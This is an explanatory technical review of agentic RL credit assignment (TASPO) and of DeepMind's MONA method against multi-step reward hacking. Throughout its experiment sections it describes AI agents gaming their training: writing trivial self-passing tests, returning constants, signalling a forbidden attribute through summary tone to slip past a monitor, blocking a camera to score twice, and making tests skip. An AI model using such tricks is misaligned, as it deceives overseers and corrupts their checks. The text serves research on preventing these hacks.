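When an agent uses tools, each turn is a natural step, so DeepSeek's first objection to step scores no longer applies. The second objection becomes more serious, because often nobody can tell until much later whether an action such as opening a file was useful. Rollouts from each turn would show whether it was, but they take a lot of compute in long tasks.

GRPO already samples several attempts at the same task, which provides information with less extra work. If some attempts succeed, they may show what the others should have done. On-policy self-distillation uses this information as a hint. The policy first acts without the hint, and a copy of it then calculates how likely each token would have been with the hint. Training moves the policy's token probabilities towards the copy's.

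However, this adds a second goal. A hint may suit one attempt but not another, and matching the copy may conflict with the outcome reward. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, self-distillation alone had a success rate of 28.1%, compared with 75.0% for GRPO and 81.7% for the two combined.

### Redistributing credit with TASPO

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use hints only to divide up the credit from the outcome. Their method, TASPO, works as follows:

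1. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and GRPO gives each attempt an advantage A based on its outcome.
2. Another language model reads the successful attempts and writes down useful guidance, such as what has to happen before a certain action. For each attempt, it keeps only guidance that fits what happened there and that has support from a different successful attempt.
3. The policy calculates how much more likely the guidance makes each action. The score dₜ for turn t is the average change in the log-probability of the action's tokens, minus the average over the attempt's turns.
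4. The method turns these scores into weights and multiplies A by them.

The weights come from

qₜ = tanh( sign(A) · dₜ / τ )

wₜ = 1 + (ε/2) · (qₜ − average q)

where τ sets how sensitive the weights are to the scores, and ε, which is below 1, limits how far a weight can move from 1. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, every weight lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The weights are therefore always positive, and they average exactly 1.

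For example, suppose an attempt with four turns succeeds and receives an advantage of 0.8. The guidance supports the first action most and the last one least, which gives weights of 1.25, 1, 1 and 0.75. If an attempt with the same scores had failed with an advantage of −0.8, the factor sign(A) would reverse the weights:

| Turn | Weight after success | Credit | Weight after failure | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
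| 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.25 | −1.0 |

The average credit is still 0.8 or −0.8. Without the reversal, the best-supported action in a failed attempt would get the most blame. If the method added step scores instead of multiplying by weights, a score of −1 for the last turn would change its credit from 0.8 to −0.2, and training would discourage that turn's action even though the attempt succeeded.

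Yang and colleagues compared TASPO with GRPO and with SDAR, which adds self-distillation as a separate training goal. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, where an agent shops on a simulated website, and a set of questions that the agent answers with a search tool. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop and the share of correct answers for search:

| Model | Task | GRPO | SDAR | TASPO |
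|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | 39.1% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| | WebShop | 43.0% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| | Search | 44.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 74.2% | 84.4% | 86.3% |
| | WebShop | 63.3% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| | Search | 36.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 78.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| | WebShop | 75.0% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| | Search | 48.6% | 49.0% | 49.8% |

TASPO beats GRPO in all nine comparisons, by 11 percentage points on average. It leads SDAR by about 4 points on average, but SDAR clearly beats it on WebShop with the largest model. TASPO's gains over GRPO are larger on tasks that allow more turns. They average 17 points on ALFWorld (up to 50 turns), 13 on WebShop (up to 15) and 4 on search (up to 4). The tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if the gains came from better credit assignment.

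Scoring whole actions also improved results. When Yang and colleagues instead gave each token its own weight, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 86.3% to 79.7%.

All methods used the same number of attempts and updates, but TASPO also needs a model to write the guidance. In the main experiments this was the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the guidance may have passed on some of that model's knowledge, as may have happened with Rahman and colleagues' PRM. Results were nearly the same when two other models wrote the guidance. It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to the larger models and longer tasks of current coding agents.

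### A mistaken scorer and a mistaken check

TASPO limits the harm from a mistaken step scorer by giving positive credit to every action in a successful attempt and negative credit to every action in a failed one, however bad the scores are. But this guarantee holds only within each attempt. Yang and colleagues note that the direction of the resulting update can still change, and a consistent mistake can reverse the credit for an action over many attempts.

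In the repair job, suppose again that the agent makes the right diagnosis in half of its attempts, and passes the tests 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. GRPO then gives an advantage of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and the right diagnosis earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Now suppose the scorer wrongly suspects the database and always gives the right diagnosis a weight of 0.5 after a pass and 1.5 after a failure. Its average credit becomes

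0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.3

and training discourages it. If the weights could move only 0.1 from 1, the average would be 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.1, and training would still favour the right diagnosis.

The protection therefore depends on ε and on how much the action matters. If the right diagnosis raised the pass rate from 10% to 90%, its average credit would stay positive even with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. But most single actions in a long task have little effect. Yang and colleagues leave the value of ε as a placeholder, so their results don't show how much protection the tested version had. TASPO does make such mistakes less likely, because its guidance comes from successful attempts rather than a reviewer's theory about the fault.

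TASPO does not protect against a mistaken outcome check. If an agent passes the tests by storing the expected answers, every turn of that attempt receives positive credit. The model-written guidance may also present the trick as a successful method, which would shift credit towards the actions that made it work and help the policy learn it faster. Even a scorer that detected the cheating could only move credit between turns, because the weights always average 1.

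## Training on immediate approval to prevent multi-step reward hacking

TASPO does not protect against attempts that fool the final check. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which stops the final check from rewarding earlier steps. MONA trains the agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval when the action looks useful for the rest of the task. If a trick takes several steps and earns reward only at the end, training does not reinforce the preparation unless the overseer approves of it.

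TAMER also uses a one-step horizon, because agents that plan further ahead tend to go in circles collecting praise. MONA instead uses the short horizon to keep the agent to plans that the overseer understands, even if the agent earns less reward as a result.

### Approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues build on the idea of approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program plays the move that its overseer would consider best, whereas a program that pursues the goal of winning will play a winning move even if its overseer does not understand it.

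The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes a later version by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and took the idea mainly from Christiano. In this version, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. People review some of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each review changes only what the AI learned to do since its previous proposal, so the real-world consequences of earlier steps never affect the training.

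The essay identifies this idea with MONA and distinguishes it from Ought's process-based systems, which depend more on limiting opaque computation within each step. Karnofsky's version allows hours of reasoning that nobody can follow, as long as the AI cannot act on the world in the meantime.

### Hacks in one step and in several

Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack single-step when one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot may flatter a user because flattering answers get better ratings. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps to get the high return, and none of them is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that could affect what it does next.

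Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are far more possible sequences than single actions, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no one has seen before. Early steps can also make later evaluations unreliable, as when an agent changes the tests that will be used to judge its work.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, so they don't fix hacks they miss. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when the overseer could not recognize one. The overseer still has to deal with single-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be easier to detect and prevent.

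### The objective

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(sₜ, a) + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

The second term is the reward that the agent can expect to earn later, after taking action a. With MONA, the agent learns to maximize

r(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a)

where rᴬ is the approval. The overseer's judgement thus replaces everything that ordinary training would learn from later rewards.

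The change to the training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward for each step, and then update the policy in the usual way.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. In the repair job, an overseer who expects the error log to reveal the fault will approve of opening it, so the agent learns to open the log before it edits any code. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent learns to plan only for benefits the overseer can foresee.

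### Why ordinary step rewards are not enough

Rewarding every step does not prevent multi-step hacks if training still adds up the rewards. The agent then learns a process that looks good at each step and leads to a high final reward, and a hidden trick can do both.

In one experiment, for example, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. A language model judges whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. This rating counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes.

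Suppose the agent can write ten varied tests, of which its program would pass 70%, or ten copies of one trivial test, which its program would always pass. All the tests are valid and correct, so both sets get the full rating. (The example leaves out some minor terms in the reward.)

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | What ordinary training compares | What MONA compares |
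|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. With MONA, the two sets of tests earn the same reward, so training gives the agent no reason to make its tests trivial. It also gives the agent no reason to make them varied, since the rating doesn't measure coverage.

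Under MONA, a slight preference from the overseer would decide which tests the agent learns to write. If the copies earned 0.08 instead of 0.1, MONA would favour the varied tests, while ordinary training would still favour the copies, by 1.08 to 0.8. For ordinary training to favour the varied tests, the overseer would have to lower the reward for the copies by more than 0.3, which means recognizing the trick and punishing it heavily. But if the overseer mistakenly preferred the copies, even slightly, MONA would train the agent to write them.

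### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if arrows lead from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward used to train that action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all the later states in a task and, through them, the later rewards. Because all these rewards count, the agent has an incentive to control the later states and rewards, including the tests, sensors or people that determine the rewards.

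MONA trains the agent only on the immediate reward and approval for each action, though the action still affects later states. The agent has reason to influence that reward and approval and the state they depend on, but no reason to influence future rewards or the states that produce them. Even an agent that knows how to prepare an undetectable hack gains nothing in training from doing so.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an important incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is, because doing so increases its reward. The theorem also holds only if later events cannot affect the approval. Otherwise, the agent could increase the reward for its present action by influencing those events.

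### Writing tests and code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings designed so that ordinary reinforcement learning leads to a multi-step hack. The experiments therefore show whether MONA can prevent such hacks, but not how often they arise in practice.

In the coding experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems, with another 500 available for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They think these instructions affected what the model tried during training.

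The agent was trained ten times with each method, using different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards, so the only difference was whether the reward for the program could reinforce the choice of tests.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | Higher | Lower |
| Performance on held-out tests | Worse | Better |

The held-out tests were high quality, and the agent had not written them. A developer who looked only at the measured reward would have picked the agent that wrote worse code.

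After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than sorting the list, because the reward included a small penalty for long code. Later in training, the agent's programs ignored the input and returned a constant. The agent trained with MONA sorted the list, and its tests covered more unusual cases.

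Both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, so MONA did not succeed just because its agent never came across the trick.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same language model decided on invented loan applications and was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality. It first had to summarize each application without the nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based only on the summary. A separate model monitored the summaries and penalized any that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

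The researchers built the data so that breaking the rule would earn more reward. The correct label matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched their cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the highest average possible without using nationality.

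Over five seeds, agents with ordinary training scored above that limit, while agents trained with MONA came close to it. The monitor imposed almost no penalties on either group. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed it and kept the rest of each application and the correct label the same. The agents with ordinary training then did much worse, but MONA's agents did about as well as before. Ordinary training had thus let the forbidden information influence decisions without the monitor detecting it.

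A low rate of penalties is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following the rules, at least if it was trained on those penalties. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They conclude that developers who reward an agent for satisfying a monitor should not use a full optimization horizon unless they can tolerate hidden violations.

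### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the attempt ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the attempt does not end when a box goes in, so the agent can score with both.

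Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 20. The agent earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the intended solution and 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the hack. The designers' true score counts the second box as −1, so the hack's true score is −0.2.

Blocking the camera takes a few steps and leads to a reward only when the second box goes in, so an agent with a one-step horizon has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves. Pushing a box towards the hole also earns nothing at first, which is why the agent needs approval. When the researchers removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

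*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the following rates from data that Google DeepMind released. The agents were neural networks trained with PPO.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes one box into the hole, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath did not train these agents again, so the figures are a more exact account of the original result and not an independent replication.

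The researchers computed the approval in this comparison from the value function of a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, so it was as good as it could be. The 99.9% result therefore shows that one-step training can make full use of excellent approval, but a person overseeing a real task could rarely provide approval that accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA works by changing the incentives, since the agent already used the hack when training began.

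### Horizons between one step and the whole task

The grid was small enough to test horizons between one step and the whole task. With a horizon of several steps, approval has the same role as the overseer's potential in the k-step objective described earlier. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but led to the camera hack more often.

The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest harmful hack takes, so a designer has to guess cautiously.

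Even then, a shorter horizon is not always safer, and a longer one does not always earn more reward. In a three-step example by Farquhar and colleagues, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. This can happen if one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and picks the better route by luck. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and picks the worse one. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon could carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the hack's first steps happen to be rewarding.

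This possibility prevents a general proof that MONA rules out hacks longer than its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are unlikely in realistic tasks and much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, the agent could also cheat in the second step alone, by writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the stored answer. The agent is rewarded for that program immediately, so one-step training can reinforce the hack as easily as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single actions.

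Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the agent wrote the tests and the program in a single reply, one reward would cover both, and the trivial tests would become a single-step hack. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. This could be a severe restriction for very capable systems.

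A long step also leaves room for a lot of reasoning. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* points out that an AI that thinks at length before each proposal benefits from predicting how the reviewers will react. Its explanations could gradually become manipulative, and false where the reviewers cannot check them. The essay still accepts that the method prevents something much more dangerous, which is reinforcing an AI for gaining money or influence in the real world without anyone noticing.

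The essay's main objection is that a very advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. It also objects that the method does little about goals that an AI develops without its training ever rewarding them. Reasoning within a step gives the AI practice in planning and inventing strategies, which it could later use for those goals. Both objections assume that future systems will learn and plan somewhat as human brains do, and the essay acknowledges that they may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that if developers give a model a particular character by other means, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning does not encourage.

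The experiments with language models also had only two steps each, so MONA had to block the influence of just one later reward. The overseer had the simple job of checking whether tests were correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality. In a 50-step repair job, the overseer would have to judge dozens of actions whose usefulness depends on what happens much later.

A further experiment could not show whether MONA prevents reward hacking, because ordinary training did not produce the expected hack. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such arrangements but never settled on one, and they ended up bidding up to their limits, as they also did with MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up, in which two agents learned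 at once over long episodes.

### Whether current systems need it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for safety requirements where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They expected MONA to become more important once agents could find strategies that people cannot understand.

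Reward hacking has since become a more practical concern. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites publications from leading AI companies showing that it can arise when they train production models. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues report that language-model agents game their evaluators over several steps, and they list MONA among the remedies. These reports weaken the case for waiting, but they do not show that MONA is now the better choice. In Thaman's tests, restricting file access and tightening the checks prevented most of the exploits without changing the optimization horizon.

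There is little new evidence for MONA itself. Heath reused the camera grid, with much shorter training runs than the original experiments. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves tasks with many turns to future work, although it predicts that hacking will be more pronounced there. By late 2026, no one appeared to have published a test of MONA on a language-model task with dozens of steps.

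## How the overseer forms approval and what that costs

MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so an agent learns a long plan only if the approval favors each step. How much of the overseer's own plan the agent learns therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Approval based on forecasts passes the gaps in those forecasts on to the agent, while waiting for results before approving lets the agent find plans that nobody foresaw, including ways to hack the reward.

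### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of actions that would help. The agent can learn steps that fit the overseer's own plan, but not steps that only a more skilled worker could use.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can learn plans that the overseer could not have carried out, but only if the overseer sees why each step helps.
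3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. The agent can learn any plan that the forecaster finds promising. It can also learn hacks, if the forecaster predicts the measured reward and not what the overseer wants.
4. The overseer takes over after the action, finishes the task in a realistic simulation or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the result. The agent cannot learn a hack that the overseer would almost never complete, but it can learn one that the overseer completes without noticing.
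5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer bases the approval on the consequences. The agent can learn nearly everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would teach it, including hacks. It cannot learn to exploit anything that the simulation leaves out.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from it as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The agent can learn everything that ordinary training teaches, and the short horizon no longer protects against anything.

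Farquhar and colleagues expect that judging usefulness without seeing what follows will often be the right choice, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. They illustrate the danger of delegation with the loan task, where traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention the hint to the overseer. In a later discussion of the method, they also agreed that with a prediction market, one can no longer claim that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

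To compare the six sources, suppose the agent in the repair job has four possible next steps. It can read the error log, as the reviewer would. It can inspect the compiled program, which seems sensible, but the reviewer could not interpret the results. It can run an odd experiment that would help find the fault but looks pointless. Or it can edit a settings file so that later test runs skip the failing tests, an edit that looks irrelevant to the repair. The table shows which steps would earn high approval.

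| Source of approval | Read the log | Inspect the compiled program | Run the odd experiment | Make the tests skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer imagines finishing the job | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reviewer judges usefulness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Better forecaster | Yes | Yes | If the forecaster sees the point | If the forecaster predicts test results |
| Reviewer finishes the job | Yes | No | If the reviewer can use the result | Yes |
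| Agent finishes in a simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the simulation has the same loophole |
| Real outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who takes over after the settings change will run the tests, see them pass and unknowingly complete the hack. The reviewer will also give the compiled program a low score, because the result depends on what the reviewer can do with it. The symmetry argument scored poorly under a weak rollout policy for the same reason. Letting the reviewer finish the job is therefore less safe than asking for a forecast, and it is also more restrictive for some good plans.

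### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on results. In this version of the loan task, a model that training no longer changed read the agent's summary of each application and made the decision. The researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary, and kept the one-step horizon.

The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to exploit the frozen model by conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model's decisions depended on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. This did not happen when the approval was a language model's judgement of the summary.

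Two summaries from the ordinary training runs show how tone can convey the information. The applications differed only in the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, and both listed an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. In the invented data, the right decision was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the one for the Welsh applicant presented the finances as sound, while the one for the English applicant warned of "very little disposable income".

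Freezing the second model did not help because a reader is likely to reject a gloomy summary even without prior coordination. In a further analysis, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training also first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later produced a better one that relied on both.

They describe approval from frozen rollouts as conceptually related to decoupled approval, the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In decoupled approval, the agent receives feedback on an action chosen separately from the one it carries out, so it gains nothing by carrying out an action that corrupts the feedback. This keeps the agent's incentives right for a certain class of corruption. But in the loan task, the decision reward itself gave an incentive to use nationality, and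 the rollout passed that incentive back to the summary without the agent having to corrupt anything.

The result also supports the earlier warning about step scores computed from rollouts. A designer who uses these scores as approval loses much of the protection that a short horizon provides.

### Noisy approval and learned approval

Forecasts avoid this problem but may be inaccurate. To test how much accuracy matters, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the grid in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. They took the value function of a policy that solved the task as intended, added random noise of different strengths, and used the result as the approval. They tried different optimization horizons at each noise level.

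With a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was better. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because the actual rewards within the horizon made up for some of the errors in the approval. Longer horizons again led to the camera hack more often, but some horizons gave good performance without hacking even when the approval was very noisy.

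This is encouraging, but the researchers could find those horizons because they knew what the hack looked like and could count how often it occurred. A designer who cannot recognize the hack cannot choose a horizon this way. The noise was also random, so it did not systematically favour blocking the camera. A real overseer's errors are less likely to be random. If a reviewer always suspects the database, or is easily impressed by confident explanations, the errors push the agent in the same direction at every step.

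Farquhar and colleagues also point to their language-model experiments, where the approval covered only part of what mattered. But the loan task is weak evidence about the quality of approval. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results stayed much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The approval may therefore have had little influence in that experiment.

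In the same camera grid, Heath replaced exact approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier predicted how likely the agent was to finish the task as intended, and another predicted how likely it was to end up hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the original agents with exact approval.

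Those numbers are weak evidence about learned approval, because the agents had very different amounts of training. The original agents trained for about a million steps, enough for about 20,000 full-length attempts of 50 steps each. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30. Heath's other runs used between 768 and 3,072 steps, mostly with a single random seed, and the agents usually just failed at the task.

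Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The 91.5% hacking rate for ordinary training comes from the long runs, so it does not show that an agent could have found the hack within 1,536 steps. Longer training with learned approval might lead to good performance or to hacking, and Heath's results, which all come from one small grid, do not show which.

The learned approval uses a classifier trained to predict hacking, which requires someone to label examples of it. But MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer cannot recognize the hack, so those labels would not exist.

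### Does far-sighted approval recreate the old incentives?

In 2020, Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind decoupled approval, questioned the value of myopic training. He argued that training on far-sighted approval requires a lot from the overseer and doesn't clearly make the agent safer. Farquhar and colleagues cite him as a critic.

Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Then the reward

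R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

makes the same policy the best one under ordinary full-horizon training. Suppose the overseer gives 0.9 for opening the error log, and the best action after that would get 0.8. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for opening the log is 0.1. An agent that looks ahead adds the 0.8 still to come and arrives at 0.9, the original approval. Every approval function therefore has a matching reward function. Ngo's point is that if the approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent does well by thinking about long-term consequences, whichever way it is trained. A one-step horizon in training does not produce an agent that only thinks one step ahead.

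Supporters of approval can accept this, because it shows only that good approval can be turned into a good reward. Designers usually face the opposite problem of an outcome reward with a loophole. In the earlier example with ten tests, the overseer would have had to rate the trivial tests 0.3 higher than the varied ones to create the same incentives as ordinary training, but rated both sets equally. Approval was safer because the overseer hadn't worked out that trivial tests lead to a high score.

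Supporters also argue that small errors do less harm in approval than in a reward. When a reward has a loophole, training pushes the agent towards plans that exploit it, and the highest-scoring plan may be disastrous. An error in approval usually makes one action look slightly better than it should. Such errors can still add up when they recur at every step, as they did in the two-row corridor. But the agent then performs badly in a way that is predictable from the overseer's judgement, and it has not been trained to find a plan that fools the overseer.

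Ngo also argues that overseers can be manipulated by their own predictions. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts how the book will continue. If the agent is planning a successful novel that also contains persuasive propaganda for AI, an overseer who predicts the text in enough detail will be influenced by the propaganda and give the first paragraph a higher score. A vaguer prediction avoids this, but then the overseer can't train the agent to carry out plans that depend on details. To train an agent to build a rocket, for example, the overseer would have to approve of the right nuts and bolts months before the rocket is finished.

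This dilemma is real when the overseer forms approval by simulating what comes next, as in the simple case of the frozen-model experiment. The argument is less convincing when the overseer judges the reasons for a step. For example, an engineer can see why a joint needs a bolt of a certain strength without imagining the whole rocket in detail. The argument still applies when the reasons are too complicated to check, which is when an overseer would most want a very capable agent's help.

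Ngo considers a compromise in which the overseer waits until an attempt is over and then scores each action with the results in view. The overseer would have to predict less, but the protection would be weaker. If the first ten actions mislead the overseer into admiring the situation that follows, all ten receive higher approval, so the overseer rewards the preparation just as ordinary training would have done.

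Farquhar and colleagues accept a more limited compromise. For an agent that operates a computer, one of them recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This prevents many simple mistakes, and the agent can gain only from hacks that already work when that result appears.

### How an agent can surpass its overseer

The usual reply to objections about the overseer's effort is that judging a proposal is easier than inventing one, so an agent can outperform its overseer, as the TAMER agents did at Bowling.

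Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose an expert follows a policy π, and the approval for an action is the return that the expert would expect to earn from the next state onward. In their theorem, an agent trained perfectly on the immediate reward plus this approval earns at least as much as the expert from every state:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

The immediate reward plus the approval equals Q_π(s, a), so one-step training on a rollout policy's advantages gives the same guarantee when the expert is the rollout policy, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

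The improvement can be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and the expert gets each one right 90% of the time. The expert succeeds in about 12% of attempts. The expert's chance of success is about 14% after a correct first step and zero after a wrong one, so the correct step gets higher approval. The same holds at every later step. An agent trained on this approval always takes the correct step and therefore always succeeds.

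The agent in this example is better than the expert because it never makes careless mistakes. It has not learned anything the expert could not recognize. The theorem also assumes that the approval accurately predicts how well the expert would do. If the expert is sometimes careless, the approval can still be right on average, and the agent can avoid the expert's mistakes. But if the expert has a mistaken belief, such as that the fault is in the database, that belief will probably distort the approval too, and the agent will learn it.

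The theorem also doesn't cover plans that only someone more skilled than the expert could finish. Approval based on the expert's own chances of success gives the first step of such a plan a low score, as it did with the compiled program. The agent will still do at least as well as the expert, as the theorem guarantees, but it may never learn the better plan.

A designer could repeat the process, using the improved agent as the new expert. If the overseer's predictions were exact, enough rounds would lead to the best possible policy. But to predict how well the improved agent would do, the overseer would have to either understand a more skilled agent or watch it work, and watching it would mean basing approval on results.

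Both the theorem and this extension concern the reward the agent receives, which may contain a loophole. In the camera grid, the policy that earns the most reward blocks the camera. If the researchers had computed the approval from that policy, MONA would have taught the agent the hack. Instead, they used approval that already included the judgement that blocking the camera was wrong.

The language-model experiments offer some evidence that an agent can improve on its overseer. True performance rose during MONA training in both the coding and loan tasks. In the loan task, the monitor and the agent started as the same model, so by the end the agent was better at the task than an untrained copy of its overseer.

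But factors other than approval also contributed to the gain. In the second step of both tasks, the agent received a reward for passing tests or making the right decision, and this reward did not depend on the overseer's skill. In the coding task, the researchers also told the agent to program badly but gave no such instruction to the model that judged its tests. A cleaner test would train an agent on approval alone and compare it with the overseer doing the task itself. This would show whether the agent learns useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of, or only ones that look impressive.

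### What an overseer cannot judge in advance

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes accepts that the method removes one danger but expects the loss of capability to become very large as AI systems improve. He allows that current systems, which are not yet very good at working things out for themselves, may lose no capability or even gain some.

He starts by pointing out how strange such an agent would be. An employee who does not care about a project still knows that there will be a meeting with the boss next week, but an agent trained this way has reason to care only about how its next proposal would look in a review. Any progress on the project therefore has to come from the reviewer's ability to tell which proposals would advance it.

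The reviewer often lacks the context to do that. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. A reviewer can't tell whether this is an excellent question without understanding the design so far. The reviewer also has to pick it out as the one that helps from perhaps a million similar proposals, so confirming that it is reasonable isn't enough. In the worst case, each review would take almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

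Steps that gather information are even harder for a reviewer to judge. Suppose an AI says it is unsure about a rule for laser safety and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. Whether the standard is worth buying depends on what the AI already knows, which the reviewer cannot see. Training would then favour steps that look useful to the reviewer over those that resolve the AI's actual uncertainty.

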